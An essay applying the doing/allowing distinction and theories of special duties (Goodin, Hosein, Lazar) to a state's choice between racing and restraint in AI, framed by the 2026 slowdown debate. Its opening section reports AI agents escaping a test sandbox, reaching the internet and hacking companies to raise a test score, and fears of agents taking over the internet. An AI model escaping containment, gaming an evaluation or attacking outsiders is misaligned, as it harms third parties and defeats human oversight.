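# Doing and Allowing Harm in a State's Choice Between Racing and Restraint in AI

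## The choice between racing and restraint, and what turns on calling it doing or allowing

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing a swimmer under water, from allowing it, such as failing to throw a drowning swimmer a rope. Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing harm of the same size. Many also think that a state's duty not to harm foreigners outranks its duty to protect its own citizens. Both views bear on whether governments should now speed up AI development or hold back. Speeding up may endanger people in other countries, who have no say in the matter, while holding back may leave a state's own people exposed to a rival that does not. If speeding up is doing harm and holding back is only allowing it, the ordinary ranking of duties favours holding back, even if the state's own citizens are somewhat worse off. If either description is wrong,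 the ranking may favour neither course, or it may favour speeding up.

### The debate of 2026

The choice between racing and restraint became a subject of public debate in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of speed, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

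A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

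The signatories explained that nobody was likely to slow down first because each company, "and country", is under heavy competitive pressure not to do so alone. A company that slows down loses customers and perhaps its place in the market, but the problem is different for a state, which may be risking the safety of people it has a duty to protect.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that since about that summer AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His second was the OpenAI break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. When others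 called for a pause in 2023, he had seen little point in one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democracies on standards and the speed of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him that progress was too fast. Martin described the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down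 without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The comparison fits companies well enough, but it is incomplete for states, because only the two prisoners stand to lose in the textbook dilemma, while an AI accident could kill people who are not players.

Amodei's plan also had a limit. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) highlights his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. Beyond that point, Amodei warned, Chinese projects could pull ahead. They would run the same risks of losing control that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies by military force, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had made the same case in a paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their present task is mostly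 to avoid squandering their advantage.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September that there could be no moratorium on AI because the United States would lose its edge to China, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He added that companies could choose to slow down without the government telling them to. He was open to Presidents Trump and Xi making commitments to each other, but not to a transnational regulator.

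Chinese commentators saw less disagreement between the American executives and officials than the Americans did. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cited experts who thought that both groups wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really do so. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, attributed the whole debate to an American habit of assuming that other countries will do to the United States what it would do to them. These are claims about motive, and an executive with a commercial interest in slowing a rival may still be right that AI is becoming hard to control. But Qi's article does identify a real asymmetry in Amodei's proposal, which paired a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports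 to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. A state that adopted all of these measures would be actively hindering its rival as well as restraining itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that they should join a global pause that included China and that each side could verify, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought such a pause very unlikely but worth attempting. He considered a partial slowdown more likely, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), with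 democracies regulating AI, export controls holding China back, and China limiting its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

The sharpest dissent on whether to pause or negotiate first came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

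Much of this disagreement is factual, about how long the American lead is, how China would respond, and how much an extra year would improve safety. Some of it is about whose interests count, and how much. Johnson spoke of American families, while Amodei spoke of danger to the United States and to the world. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee, signed the July statement "as a foreign national". Like most people an AI catastrophe could reach, Ryan has a stake in what Washington decides but no vote there.

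### Terms

A state is *racing* when it acts mainly to reach advanced AI before a rival and accepts less caution in exchange for speed. A delivery firm does the same when it tells its drivers to skip the morning brake check so that they arrive before a competitor's. A state exercises *restraint* when it slows, pauses or limits AI development that it could have pushed faster, as when the firm keeps the brake check and arrives second. Amodei's pacing would slow development only as far as a lead allows, while Lifland's pause would involve much more restraint. Johnson's policy of leaving companies to regulate themselves is harder to classify, because a government that merely declines to interfere has not obviously acted.

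*Doing harm* means bringing a harm about, as when someone pushes a swimmer under. *Allowing harm* means failing to prevent a harm that one could have prevented, as when someone could throw the drowning swimmer a rope but doesn't. *Enabling harm* means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm, as when someone pulls away a rope that a stranger has already thrown to the swimmer. Philosophers disagree about whether the person who pulls the rope away does harm, allows it, or falls into a separate category.

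The same distinction applies to duties. A *negative duty* is a duty not to do harm, such as a motorist's duty not to run anyone over. A *positive duty* is a duty to aid or protect, such as a passer-by's duty to call an ambulance. A *special duty* is owed to particular people because of a relationship. Parents, for example, have a duty to feed their own children that they don't have to their neighbours' children. Most people think shared citizenship also creates special duties, and that the most important is protection from foreign attack.

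The *usual priority* is the view that a state's negative duties to foreigners outrank its positive duties to compatriots when the stakes are similar. On this view a government may not save one of its own towns from a toxic spill by piping the waste across the border into a town of the same size. The usual reason given is that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed by others than to be helped by them.

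The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easy to confuse with the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. A pilot who bombs a city to terrorise its people intends their deaths, while a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the families next door will die, only foresees theirs. Both pilots do harm. An heir who lets his rich uncle drown when he could throw him a rope intends the death but only allows it. So a government that says it never meant to hurt anyone abroad is addressing its intentions, not whether it did harm or allowed it. Nobody in the 2026 debate supposed that a racing state would want its AI systems to escape control, but it is still an open question whether the state would be doing harm or allowing it if they did.

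The other distinction is between certain and probable harm. A factory may release a chemical that is sure to kill someone downstream, or one that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, but it releases the chemical in both cases. A lifeguard who walks off fails to protect swimmers, whether one is already in trouble or the morning is calm and trouble is unlikely. Low odds of harm make a course of action easier to justify, but they do not turn doing into allowing. They also raise the separate question of whether exposing people to a risk harms them at all if the risk never comes to anything.

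### State A, rival B and everyone else

Suppose state A's companies lead those of its rival, state B, by about a year. A can race, keeping its lead by cutting short its safety work, but one of its systems might then escape control and kill people in many countries. Or A can hold back for two years to make its systems safer. B will not hold back, so it would reach advanced AI first and might then use its systems to attack or subjugate A's people. B has refused A's offer of a treaty. People in the rest of the world build no advanced AI and cannot vote in either state.

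At first, the case includes only the danger racing poses abroad and the danger restraint poses at home, because the two duties conflict over these. It leaves out the danger racing poses to A's own citizens, though a system that escapes control will not stop at the border. It also leaves out the possibilities that restraint will put other countries at B's mercy too, and that B's systems will escape control, as Amodei feared Chinese projects might.

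Two more assumptions can be challenged on the facts. Lifland would dispute that B's refusal is fixed, since the point of pausing first is to change what the rival does. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but doubts that a lead in AI turns so easily into domination. A rival might be ahead in language models but behind in drones, factories or cyber defence, and the gap that matters is one in a particular capability that the other side cannot counter. If Bauschard is right, restraint may endanger A's people less than the case assumes.

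Whether a government classes racing as doing harm or allowing it can change its decision, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose racing adds a 1% chance that 100 million foreigners die, or one million expected deaths, and restraint adds a 1.5% chance that 100 million of A's citizens die, or one and a half million expected deaths. A government that only counted lives would race. But suppose the government thinks doing harm needs twice as much justification as allowing it, and regards racing as doing harm and restraint as allowing it. It will then race only if restraint would lead to more than two million expected deaths, so it chooses restraint. If someone persuades it that racing merely allows the foreign deaths, they no longer need the extra justification and it will race, even though the probabilities are the same.

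More generally, let F be the expected deaths abroad that racing adds, C the expected deaths at home that restraint adds, and w the extra weight on doing harm, with w greater than 1. A government that classifies the two courses in the first way chooses restraint whenever wF is greater than C. The classification changes the choice only when C lies between F and wF. If C is below F, restraint is better on a plain count of lives, and if C is above wF, racing is better even with the extra weight. The formula is cruder than most philosophers' views. Many of them treat the ban on doing harm as a constraint that only enormous stakes can override, and the formula gives no extra weight to compatriots. Still, it shows that the classification matters most when the dangers on the two sides are roughly equal, and that it matters over a wider range the more weight one puts on not doing harm.

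### An argument for restraint and an argument for racing

The executives and officials of 2026 argued mostly about consequences. Here is the case for restraint in philosophers' terms, which are not the speakers' own.

1. If A races, it does harm to foreigners.
2. If A holds back, it only allows harm to its compatriots, and B does that harm.
3. When the stakes are similar, a state's negative duties to foreigners outrank its positive duties to compatriots.
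4. The stakes are similar.

Therefore A should hold back.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and each premise has some support. Amodei himself called building AI too fast "reckless", a word people usually apply to someone who acts, such as a driver, and seldom to a bystander. He wrote that not building it might simply place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. That sounds more like failing to prevent something, though a critic could argue that the active verb "place" suggests doing harm.

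The case for racing denies one or both of the classifications.

5. Racing does not do harm to foreigners, or restraint does harm to compatriots, or both.
6. When a state's duties to foreigners and to compatriots are of the same kind, and the stakes are similar, its special duty to compatriots tips the balance.
7. When a state's only negative duty is to its compatriots, and the stakes are similar, that duty outranks its positive duties to foreigners.

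Therefore, given that the stakes are similar, A may race, and perhaps must.

The strength of state A's case for putting its own people first depends on whether racing does harm abroad or merely allows it. Suppose first that racing merely allows harm, perhaps because state B would build the same dangerous system anyway. A is then like a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, a stranger or her own daughter. Hardly anyone would blame her for saving her daughter, and many would blame her for saving the stranger instead.

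Suppose instead that racing does harm abroad and restraint does harm at home, perhaps because a government that forbids its own companies to build defences takes those defences away from its people. A is then more like a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hit either a relative or a stranger. It is much less clear that the driver may hit the stranger to spare the relative. Premise 6 is easy to accept about rescue but hard to accept about running people over, so a defender of racing who says that restraint does harm has more to prove.

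The remaining possibility, which few people would at first find a natural description, is that racing only allows harm while restraint does harm. In that case, the ordinary preference for not doing harm favours compatriots, and A must race unless the stakes abroad are much higher.

Whether A may race or must race depends on whether its special duties to its own citizens permit it to favour them or require it to. If they only permit it, A may race or accept the danger for the sake of people abroad. If they require it, as a lawyer's duty to a client requires the lawyer to put the client first, A's government has no right to accept that danger on its citizens' behalf, so it must race.

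A supporter of racing can also accept both classifications but deny that the stakes are similar. This is closer to what Johnson and Amodei said about China. If a rival's lead would mean the military domination of every democracy, a state might be justified in doing some harm abroad to prevent it, just as most people accept some civilian deaths in a war of self-defence. This argument depends on evidence about how much advantage a lead gives and how long it lasts, which analysing the word "doing" cannot provide.

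Each of the disputed premises raises a question of its own, and several of the questions bear on the same premise.

| Question | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Why should duties not to harm foreigners outrank duties to protect compatriots? | 3, the usual priority |
| Does the distinction between doing and allowing apply to states, which act largely by permitting and forbidding? | 1 and 2 together |
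| Does speeding up AI development do harm to foreigners, when companies build the systems and others may misuse them? | 1 |
| Does imposing a risk count as doing harm? | 1, since the harm abroad is only probable |
| Does it matter that a rival would build the same system anyway? | 1 |
| Does restraint merely allow harm to compatriots, or does it enable or do it? | 2 |
| Does the distinction carry any moral weight, or does it only reflect how people happen to react to cases? | 3, and 7 with it |
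| Which duty wins if both courses do harm, or both allow it? | 6 |

The first of these is the usual priority of not doing harm over protecting one's own people. If a state may freely trade harm to foreigners against protection for its own people, it hardly matters whether racing counts as doing or allowing harm, and the only remaining question is how large the dangers are.

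## Why duties not to harm foreigners usually outrank duties to protect compatriots

The political theorist Goodin (1988) argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that a state must do more to help its citizens than to help foreigners, but must often take more care not to harm foreigners than not to harm its citizens. People usually assume that a state owes its own citizens better treatment in both respects, which on this account is only half true.

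### Burdens a state may place only on its own people

Goodin used the law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. He looked to domestic public law for what a state may do to its citizens, and to international law for what it may do to everyone else. He relied mostly on customary law because it reflects the judgement of many people over a long time, whereas a few people can write a statute on impulse.

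A state may conscript its citizens, even those who live abroad. The long-standing international rule is that it may not conscript foreigners, even those who live on its territory, although the United States does conscript permanent residents. A state may dam or divert a river that lies wholly within its borders, even if this disadvantages citizens downstream, but not a river that flows into another country. It may let a factory emit fumes that damage its citizens' health and property, but not if the fumes cross the border.

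A state may also cap what a company must pay its citizens after an accident. When Goodin wrote, American law limited a nuclear plant operator's liability to $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have limited what Canadians could recover to that amount.

By contrast, a state has stronger duties to help its citizens than to help foreigners. It must protect its citizens from attack, even when they are abroad, and ensure that they have basic necessities. Unless it has signed a treaty, it has no such legal duties to foreigners beyond its borders.

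These examples don't quite establish that a state's duty not to harm foreigners usually outranks its duty to protect citizens, because they mostly compare the duty not to harm foreigners with the duty not to harm citizens. The river and the fumes come closest, because a government normally diverts a river or tolerates a dirty factory to benefit somebody at home, and that benefit does not excuse the damage abroad. But most of the examples concern money, property and health, and the rules may change when a whole town's survival is at stake. The law on requisitioning ships supports this possibility. Britain could requisition a British ship in Dutch waters to supply its troops, but it could take a Dutch ship in British waters only in an extreme emergency.

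### What special duties would have to be like

A state owes its own citizens more help than it owes foreigners, but it needs a better excuse for letting fumes drift over foreigners than over its own citizens. The common idea that a special relationship magnifies duties people already have to everyone doesn't explain this difference. It does explain why it is wrong to let anyone starve but worse to let one's own sister starve. But a special relationship should magnify negative duties as well as positive ones. If shared citizenship strengthens the duty to feed people, it should also strengthen the duty not to poison them, and a state would need a better excuse for exposing its own citizens to the fumes than for exposing foreigners.

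Another idea is that special relationships create new duties. Nobody has a general duty to give a stranger a room, but a landlord who signs a lease owes the tenant one. This explains why citizens can demand things from their state that foreigners cannot. But contracts also create new duties not to harm. A supplier who was free to stop deliveries may lose that freedom by signing a contract. If citizenship worked the same way, it would give citizens extra protection against their own state, but it seems to remove some of the protection that everyone else has.

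Goodin thought both ideas could fit the facts only if we remember that a relationship binds both sides. Compatriots must pay taxes and perhaps fight for one another. On this mutual-benefit model, a state is like a club. It may impose burdens on its members as long as some good comes of them, because members share in the benefits, but it must not impose them on outsiders, who receive none. The model easily explains taxes and conscription. It explains the cases of rivers and fumes only if we suppose that a society that permits some pollution leaves everyone better off in the long run, including the people downwind.

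Goodin did not discuss AI, but the model applies naturally to it. A state that races could tell its citizens that they may fairly bear some of the risk of an accident because they will share in the security and wealth that AI brings. It could not say this to foreigners. Some of the benefits may reach them too, but they have not joined the arrangement and have no say in its terms.

Goodin still rejected the mutual-benefit model because it gives the wrong answer about who belongs. It would include guest workers, who may contribute to a society for decades while the state denies them many of the rights of citizens. It would exclude a child with a severe disability who may never contribute as much as her care costs, yet she is a full citizen, and most people are glad that she is.

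He himself proposed that special duties are general duties that people have divided among themselves. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. If they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then takes on everyone's duty to rescue. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for a similar reason. On this *assigned responsibility* model, states are a way of giving every person in the world a protector. A state must look after the people in its charge, and may ask them for sacrifices in doing so. It usually owes other states' citizens little help, but it wrongs them if it injures them.

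The model supports the usual priority for a reason Goodin left implicit. People appoint lifeguards to rescue swimmers, so it would be strange if the appointment allowed a lifeguard to push someone under at the next beach to save a swimmer at her own.

Goodin argued that people whose own state cannot or will not protect them become the responsibility of all states together, just as a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error becomes the responsibility of all the doctors. This weakens the claims of compatriots more than most people expect. Goodin had refugees in mind, and he thought the world assigns protectors so imperfectly that it is often wrong to give compatriots priority at all. If an AI system escaped control in state A, most other governments probably could not protect their people from it. A would then owe those people some help, in addition to its duty not to harm them.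 But A's own citizens may have nobody else to protect them from its rival, state B.

The model is least convincing when applied to families, since few parents think of their child as a responsibility assigned to them by the world. Goodin recognized this, and thought that arguments from personal attachment apply strongly to personal ties but only very weakly to shared nationality.

### Promising what belongs to someone else

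Another defence of the priority starts from what people can commit themselves to do. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein asked whether a special duty to one person can ever make it permissible to harm another. If it could, the United States could much more easily justify killing or torturing foreigners to protect Americans.

Hosein imagined someone offering a man theatre tickets if he will stab a bystander with his pen. The man accepts, but it would still be wrong for him to stab her. Hosein thought it more natural to say that the promise gives him no reason to stab her than to say that it gives him a reason which her right not to be stabbed outweighs. The man should return the tickets or otherwise make it up to the person who offered them.

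A second example shows why. Zaida offers the man tickets in exchange for an iPod. If he has one, he can transfer his rights over it to her, and he owes it to her once she hands over the tickets. But if he has ruined his own and offers her a friend's instead, she acquires no claim to it, because he had no rights over it to give her. He has no rights over the bystander's body either, so he cannot give anyone a claim to have him stab the bystander.

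Hosein concluded that people can acquire special duties only within the limits set by other people's rights not to be harmed. Suppose it is wrong to destroy one stranger's leg to save another stranger's life. A woman who becomes Bob's bodyguard acquires a special duty to step in front of a punch for him, which she can take on because her own body is hers to put at risk. But she still may not destroy a stranger's leg to save him. Similarly, adopting a child does not entitle anyone to harm other children for its sake.

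The principle permits some harm to foreigners. Hosein accepted that both people and states may inflict harm when the benefit is large enough. But he claimed that the benefit must be just as large when it goes to someone the state has a special duty to protect as when it goes to a stranger. This is a reason not to give compatriots extra weight when comparing wF with C, at least when racing does harm and restraint only allows it.

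One objection is that a bodyguard chooses her job, while a state does not promise anything to each new citizen. Hosein doubted that the difference matters, and pointed out that firefighters and most other individual officials do take on their duties voluntarily. A harder problem is that the iPod example works because a promise transfers rights, and a mother's duty to her daughter does not seem to consist of rights she has transferred. Someone who thinks the duty comes from the relationship itself can accept everything Hosein said about promises and still hold that a mother has a reason to harm a stranger for her daughter's sake.

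He had a fallback argument for readers who reject the principle. Even if special duties do count in favour of harming outsiders, they may not count for enough, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they exactly balanced the duty not to harm. Police who have promised to protect a witness may not kill an innocent bystander to keep her alive. Someone who owes a friend his life may not kill an innocent person to repay the debt. If citizens are tied together by shared culture and identity, those ties are surely no stronger than the ties within a close family, and people may not kill outsiders to save their relatives. A state therefore may not kill a foreigner merely to save a citizen.

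This argument is effective against anyone who agrees about families. Most people probably do, but the chief opponent of the usual priority does not.

### Mending roads and dumping waste

Ordinary opinion about state policy follows the same pattern. Barry compared two cases in *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm*. In the first, a wealthy country spends a large sum to make serious accidents slightly less likely on a stretch of road, when the same money could have saved hundreds of lives if spent on clean water somewhere poorer. Most people think the country may do this, and perhaps that it should. In the second, a country dumps toxic waste in a neighbour's water supply. Hardly anyone thinks this is permissible, even if it is the only way to prevent much larger health problems among the country's own people.

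To explain the contrast, Barry drew on Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who writes on global poverty. Pogge holds that reasons for favouring one's own people can be weighty when a state fails to prevent harm abroad, but are much less weighty when the state does the harm itself. This is a little weaker than Hosein's principle, because it still lets a state give its own people a little extra weight when it does harm.

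Barry thought that Pogge's account was right but incomplete, because states often affect each other in ways that are neither doing harm nor merely failing to prevent it. A rich country's export subsidies may ruin another country's farmers, and its immigration rules may draw away another country's nurses. He classed such cases as enabling harm, and suggested that a state may favour its own people more in these cases than when it does harm, but less than when it merely fails to prevent harm. Some writers, however, treat enabling harm as no better than doing it, and others treat it as no worse than failing to prevent it. The case for putting the duty not to harm foreigners first is therefore strongest when a state clearly does harm, as with the toxic waste.

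People who think nations are important can still accept a ranking like this. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argued that national communities are valuable in themselves and make democracy and social justice possible, so they are much more than a convenient way of assigning protectors. He still thought that states must balance partiality against everyone's human rights and the duty to deal fairly with outsiders. He let states favour their members in positive duties, and he ranked justice at home above aid to outsiders whom others have failed. Goodin would disagree, since on his model those outsiders are everybody's responsibility. But they disagree about how much help a state owes abroad, and neither treats the duty not to harm outsiders as just another claim on a state's generosity.

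### Killing to protect one's own

The question is hardest in war, because wars kill many people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. If nothing can override that right, no war is ever justified. Lazar (2013), in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argued that *associative duties* help override it. People owe these duties to those with whom they share a valuable relationship, such as their children, friends or fellow soldiers. He knew he was disagreeing with most philosophers, who hold that such duties cannot override serious duties not to harm.

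Lazar's argument begins with a meteor that is about to kill five people. A woman can deflect it with a missile, but it will then kill a sixth person, C. Most people think she may deflect it, and Lazar thought she ought to. Now suppose there are two meteors, one heading for five strangers and the other for her daughter. She has only one missile, and whichever meteor she hits will land harmlessly. Lazar thought she must save her daughter. Finally, suppose a single meteor is heading for her daughter, and if she deflects it, it will kill C.

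If her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons to save the five, and her reasons to save the five outweigh her reasons not to kill C, then her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons not to kill C. So she should deflect the meteor. Lazar illustrated this with some invented weights:

| Her reasons | The person's interests | How she would be treating the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
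| Not to kill C | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| To save five strangers | 5 × 100 | 5 × 110 | 1,050 |
| To save her daughter | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |

Whatever the exact numbers, if the five outweigh C and the daughter outweighs the five, the daughter outweighs C. The argument assumes that each reason weighs the same in every case, which someone who accepts Hosein's principle would deny. On that view, the woman's special duty to her daughter counts in full when she is choosing whom to rescue, but adds nothing when the rescue involves killing someone. Lazar anticipated such objections and replied that anyone who rejects this kind of argument must explain exactly where it fails. The iPod example offers an explanation for promises, but it less clearly applies to a mother's duty to her child.

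The second case is also open to doubt, because many people would say that the woman *may* save her daughter instead of the five, but not that she *must*, and unlike reasons, permissions are not transitive. In Lazar's example, a woman may deflect two meteors from ten people even if this kills two others, and she may save her own life instead of the ten, but she surely may not kill the two to save herself. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that a mother is required to choose her daughter over five strangers, although he believed it. Even if she is not required to, he suggested, her duty to her daughter might be an essential part of what permits her to save her daughter. He also argued that anyone who would let her deflect a meteor onto C to save her own life should let her do so to save a daughter she would die for.

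Lazar extended the argument about mothers and daughters to states by imagining a village of a hundred families. Raiders attack it on horseback, each with an innocent person tied to his horse as a shield. Each villager fights to protect his own family, though this endangers the captives. Later the villagers appoint their best fighters as a militia. Lazar asked why, if each villager was justified in fighting for his family, the justification should disappear when the militia fights for them all. An army acts on its citizens' behalf, as a bailiff does for a creditor when collecting a debt. A state can thus act on its citizens' duties to their families, even if compatriots as such owe each other nothing special. This weakens Hosein's fallback argument, because it no longer matters that national ties are looser than family ties.

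Lazar set strict limits to the argument. When the lives at stake are equal in number, it justifies killing an innocent person only as a foreseen side effect, and only when the killer gains nothing from the victim's presence. The woman with the missile would be just as well off if C were somewhere else. But if her daughter is dying of organ failure, she may not kill C for his organs, because then she would be using him. The argument also doesn't justify a war against an invader who threatens only a country's political institutions, since it is doubtful that parents owe it to their children to kill to protect those institutions. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that armies also kill innocent people intentionally, which the meteor cases do not explain. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar attributed the apparent gap to his own unclear writing.

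McMahan's objection matters less for AI, which Lazar did not discuss. If racing led to deaths abroad, the racing state would not have intended them or gained anything from the victims' presence, so Lazar's argument would cover them. But the argument would support racing only to save citizens' lives, not merely to preserve their independence from a rival that would rule them without killing them. Lazar also thought that people often protect their families best by preventing war. A government relying on his argument would have to show that it could not protect its citizens by negotiation.

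### Whether a nation is more like a family or a race

Lazar avoided relying on any special bond between compatriots, but other defenders of partiality think there is one. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Hurka pointed out that people approve of caring more about their own children than about strangers, but mostly condemn caring more about their own race. He asked whether national partiality is more like the first or the second. The answer depends on what makes partiality appropriate in a family, and how far the members of a nation stand in the same relation to each other.

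Hurka has argued that in war a government may give its own civilians' lives more weight than enemy civilians' lives, though the preference should be weaker than a parent's for a child. One objection is that people may favour their own when handing out benefits but not when doing harm, since a father may not kill a stranger to save his daughter. Hurka replied that a father may not kill one stranger even to save five daughters who need organ transplants. If the same rule applied in war, a state could not kill a few enemy civilians in the course of saving many more of its own, and few people other than pacifists believe that.

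This reply shows that the ban on harming innocent people is less strict in war than in a hospital, but not that nationality is the reason. Hosein could agree that a state may kill a few foreign civilians to save a great many of its own, and add that it may do the same to save a great many strangers.

A more recent defence concedes that people may not kill for their compatriots in everyday life. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argued that some relationships give people reasons to favour each other only in certain contexts or over certain goods. Colleagues, for example, may owe each other help with their work but not a share of their savings. If nationality is similar, compatriots might have a special claim in war that they lack in everyday life. Defenders of this view still have to explain why war is a context in which compatriots have that claim, and say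 whether an AI race is another, since it resembles both a military contest and a commercial one.

People who agree that compatriots deserve extra weight may still disagree about how much harm this can justify. McMahan argues that Israel's invasion of Gaza killed too many Palestinian civilians for the number of Israeli lives it saved, even after giving special weight to the lives of compatriots. Lucas (2025) disputes this argument in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, partly because of how McMahan handles associative duties.

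### A flood on the border

Suppose a flood is about to drown a thousand people in a border town. Their government can save them by opening a sluice, but the diverted water would drown a thousand people in a foreign town. There is no time to evacuate either town.

On Goodin's model, the government is responsible for protecting its own town, but that does not entitle it to drown people in another. Hosein would start from what an engineer with no ties to either town may do. She may not redirect a flood from a thousand strangers onto a thousand others, so the government may not either. Lazar's argument favours redirecting the flood, if it extends from soldiers to officials who control sluices. Many citizens have children, parents and friends in the threatened town, and the government would be acting for them. It would foresee the deaths abroad without intending them, and the foreign town's presence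 would not help it save its own.

The two sides disagree only when the government would have to do harm and the numbers of people saved and killed are close. If only ten people lived in the foreign town, the two sides would probably agree. Even an engineer with no ties to either town might open the sluice to save a thousand people even if ten others would die, so Hosein could let the government do the same. The two sides would also agree if both towns were already flooding and the government had to decide where to send its rescue boats, because almost everyone thinks it may send them to its own people first.

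In that range, the case for the usual priority is stronger. Lazar's reasoning applies equally to the foreign government, whose citizens also have families. If that government had its own sluice, it could send the water back with the same justification. Lazar accepted something like this in war, where he thought soldiers on both sides can sometimes be justified in fighting. This is a serious drawback, though not a contradiction, in a principle meant to guide states, especially in an AI race, where it could justify each of two rivals in endangering the other's people and everyone else. The version of the argument that Lazar preferred also depends on the claim that a mother must choose her daughter over five strangers, which he could not prove. Still, anyone who is sure of that claim, or who accepts either of his other two arguments for the same conclusion, has a reason to doubt the usual priority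 when citizens' lives are at stake.

### What the priority claims

The usual priority can now be stated exactly. *When the stakes are similar, a state ought not to do harm to foreigners in order to protect its own citizens from harm.*

The stakes are similar when the harms are about equally severe, about equally likely, and would fall on about the same number of people. Death in one country is not similar to lost wages in another, nor is a near-certain disaster similar to a remote one. The stakes need not be equal, or the priority would almost never apply. If a state may not drown a thousand foreigners to save a thousand citizens, it may not drown them to save eleven hundred either. Nobody has shown exactly how much the stakes can differ and still count as similar.

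The priority protects foreigners who have not agreed to bear the harm and are not responsible for the danger to the state's citizens, so it does not stop a state from fighting off an invading army. In the case of A and B, it mainly protects people in the rest of the world, who build no advanced AI and do not threaten anyone.

The priority of not harming foreigners over protecting compatriots does not imply that foreigners' lives matter more than citizens' lives, or that a state must rescue foreigners first. It also does not determine what a state should do if every option would do harm, or if every option would only allow harm. Many defenders of the priority, including Hosein, accept that it gives way when the stakes at home are far larger than the stakes abroad.

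## Whether the distinction applies to states

The usual priority assumes that a state, like a person, sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. Some American legal scholars accept the distinction for people but reject it for governments. If they are right, premises 1 and 2 of the argument for restraint both fail, because racing is no more a case of doing harm than restraint is. The extra weight w then no longer applies, and state A need only compare the expected deaths abroad from racing with the expected deaths at home from restraint. In the earlier example, racing was expected to cause one million deaths and restraint one and a half million, so A would race.

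### Rights that cost money

In *The Cost of Rights*, Holmes and Sunstein (1999) argued that a state's duty not to imprison the innocent does not differ in kind from its duty to protect people from crime, because it can fulfil neither by doing nothing. Many people think of the right not to go to prison for someone else's crime as a right that the government leave them alone. But to keep innocent people out of prison, a state has to write rules for arrests and trials, pay inspectors to check whether officials follow them, and force those who don't to comply. This costs tax money, and catching burglars takes money and staff as well.

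A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Counting the cost of feeling free* noticed "a touch of conceptual glibness" in the book but liked its common sense. The reviewer cared most about whether police training works well enough that officers will not in practice torture anyone, and whether somebody will stop them if they are tempted.

Holmes and Sunstein's observation also applies to AI. A government needs inspectors, licences and penalties to make its companies go slowly, but it may have to do very little to stay ahead if they are already eager to move fast.

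### Eighteen murders for each execution

A more ambitious argument concerns the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) asked what would follow if each execution prevented about eighteen murders, as a leading American study had estimated. Other researchers doubted that executions deter anyone. Richard Berk, reviewing the data behind a similar study, found that the evidence became much weaker once he left out Texas, which executes more people than any other US state. Sunstein and Vermeule knew of these doubts, and one of the two also had moral doubts about the death penalty.

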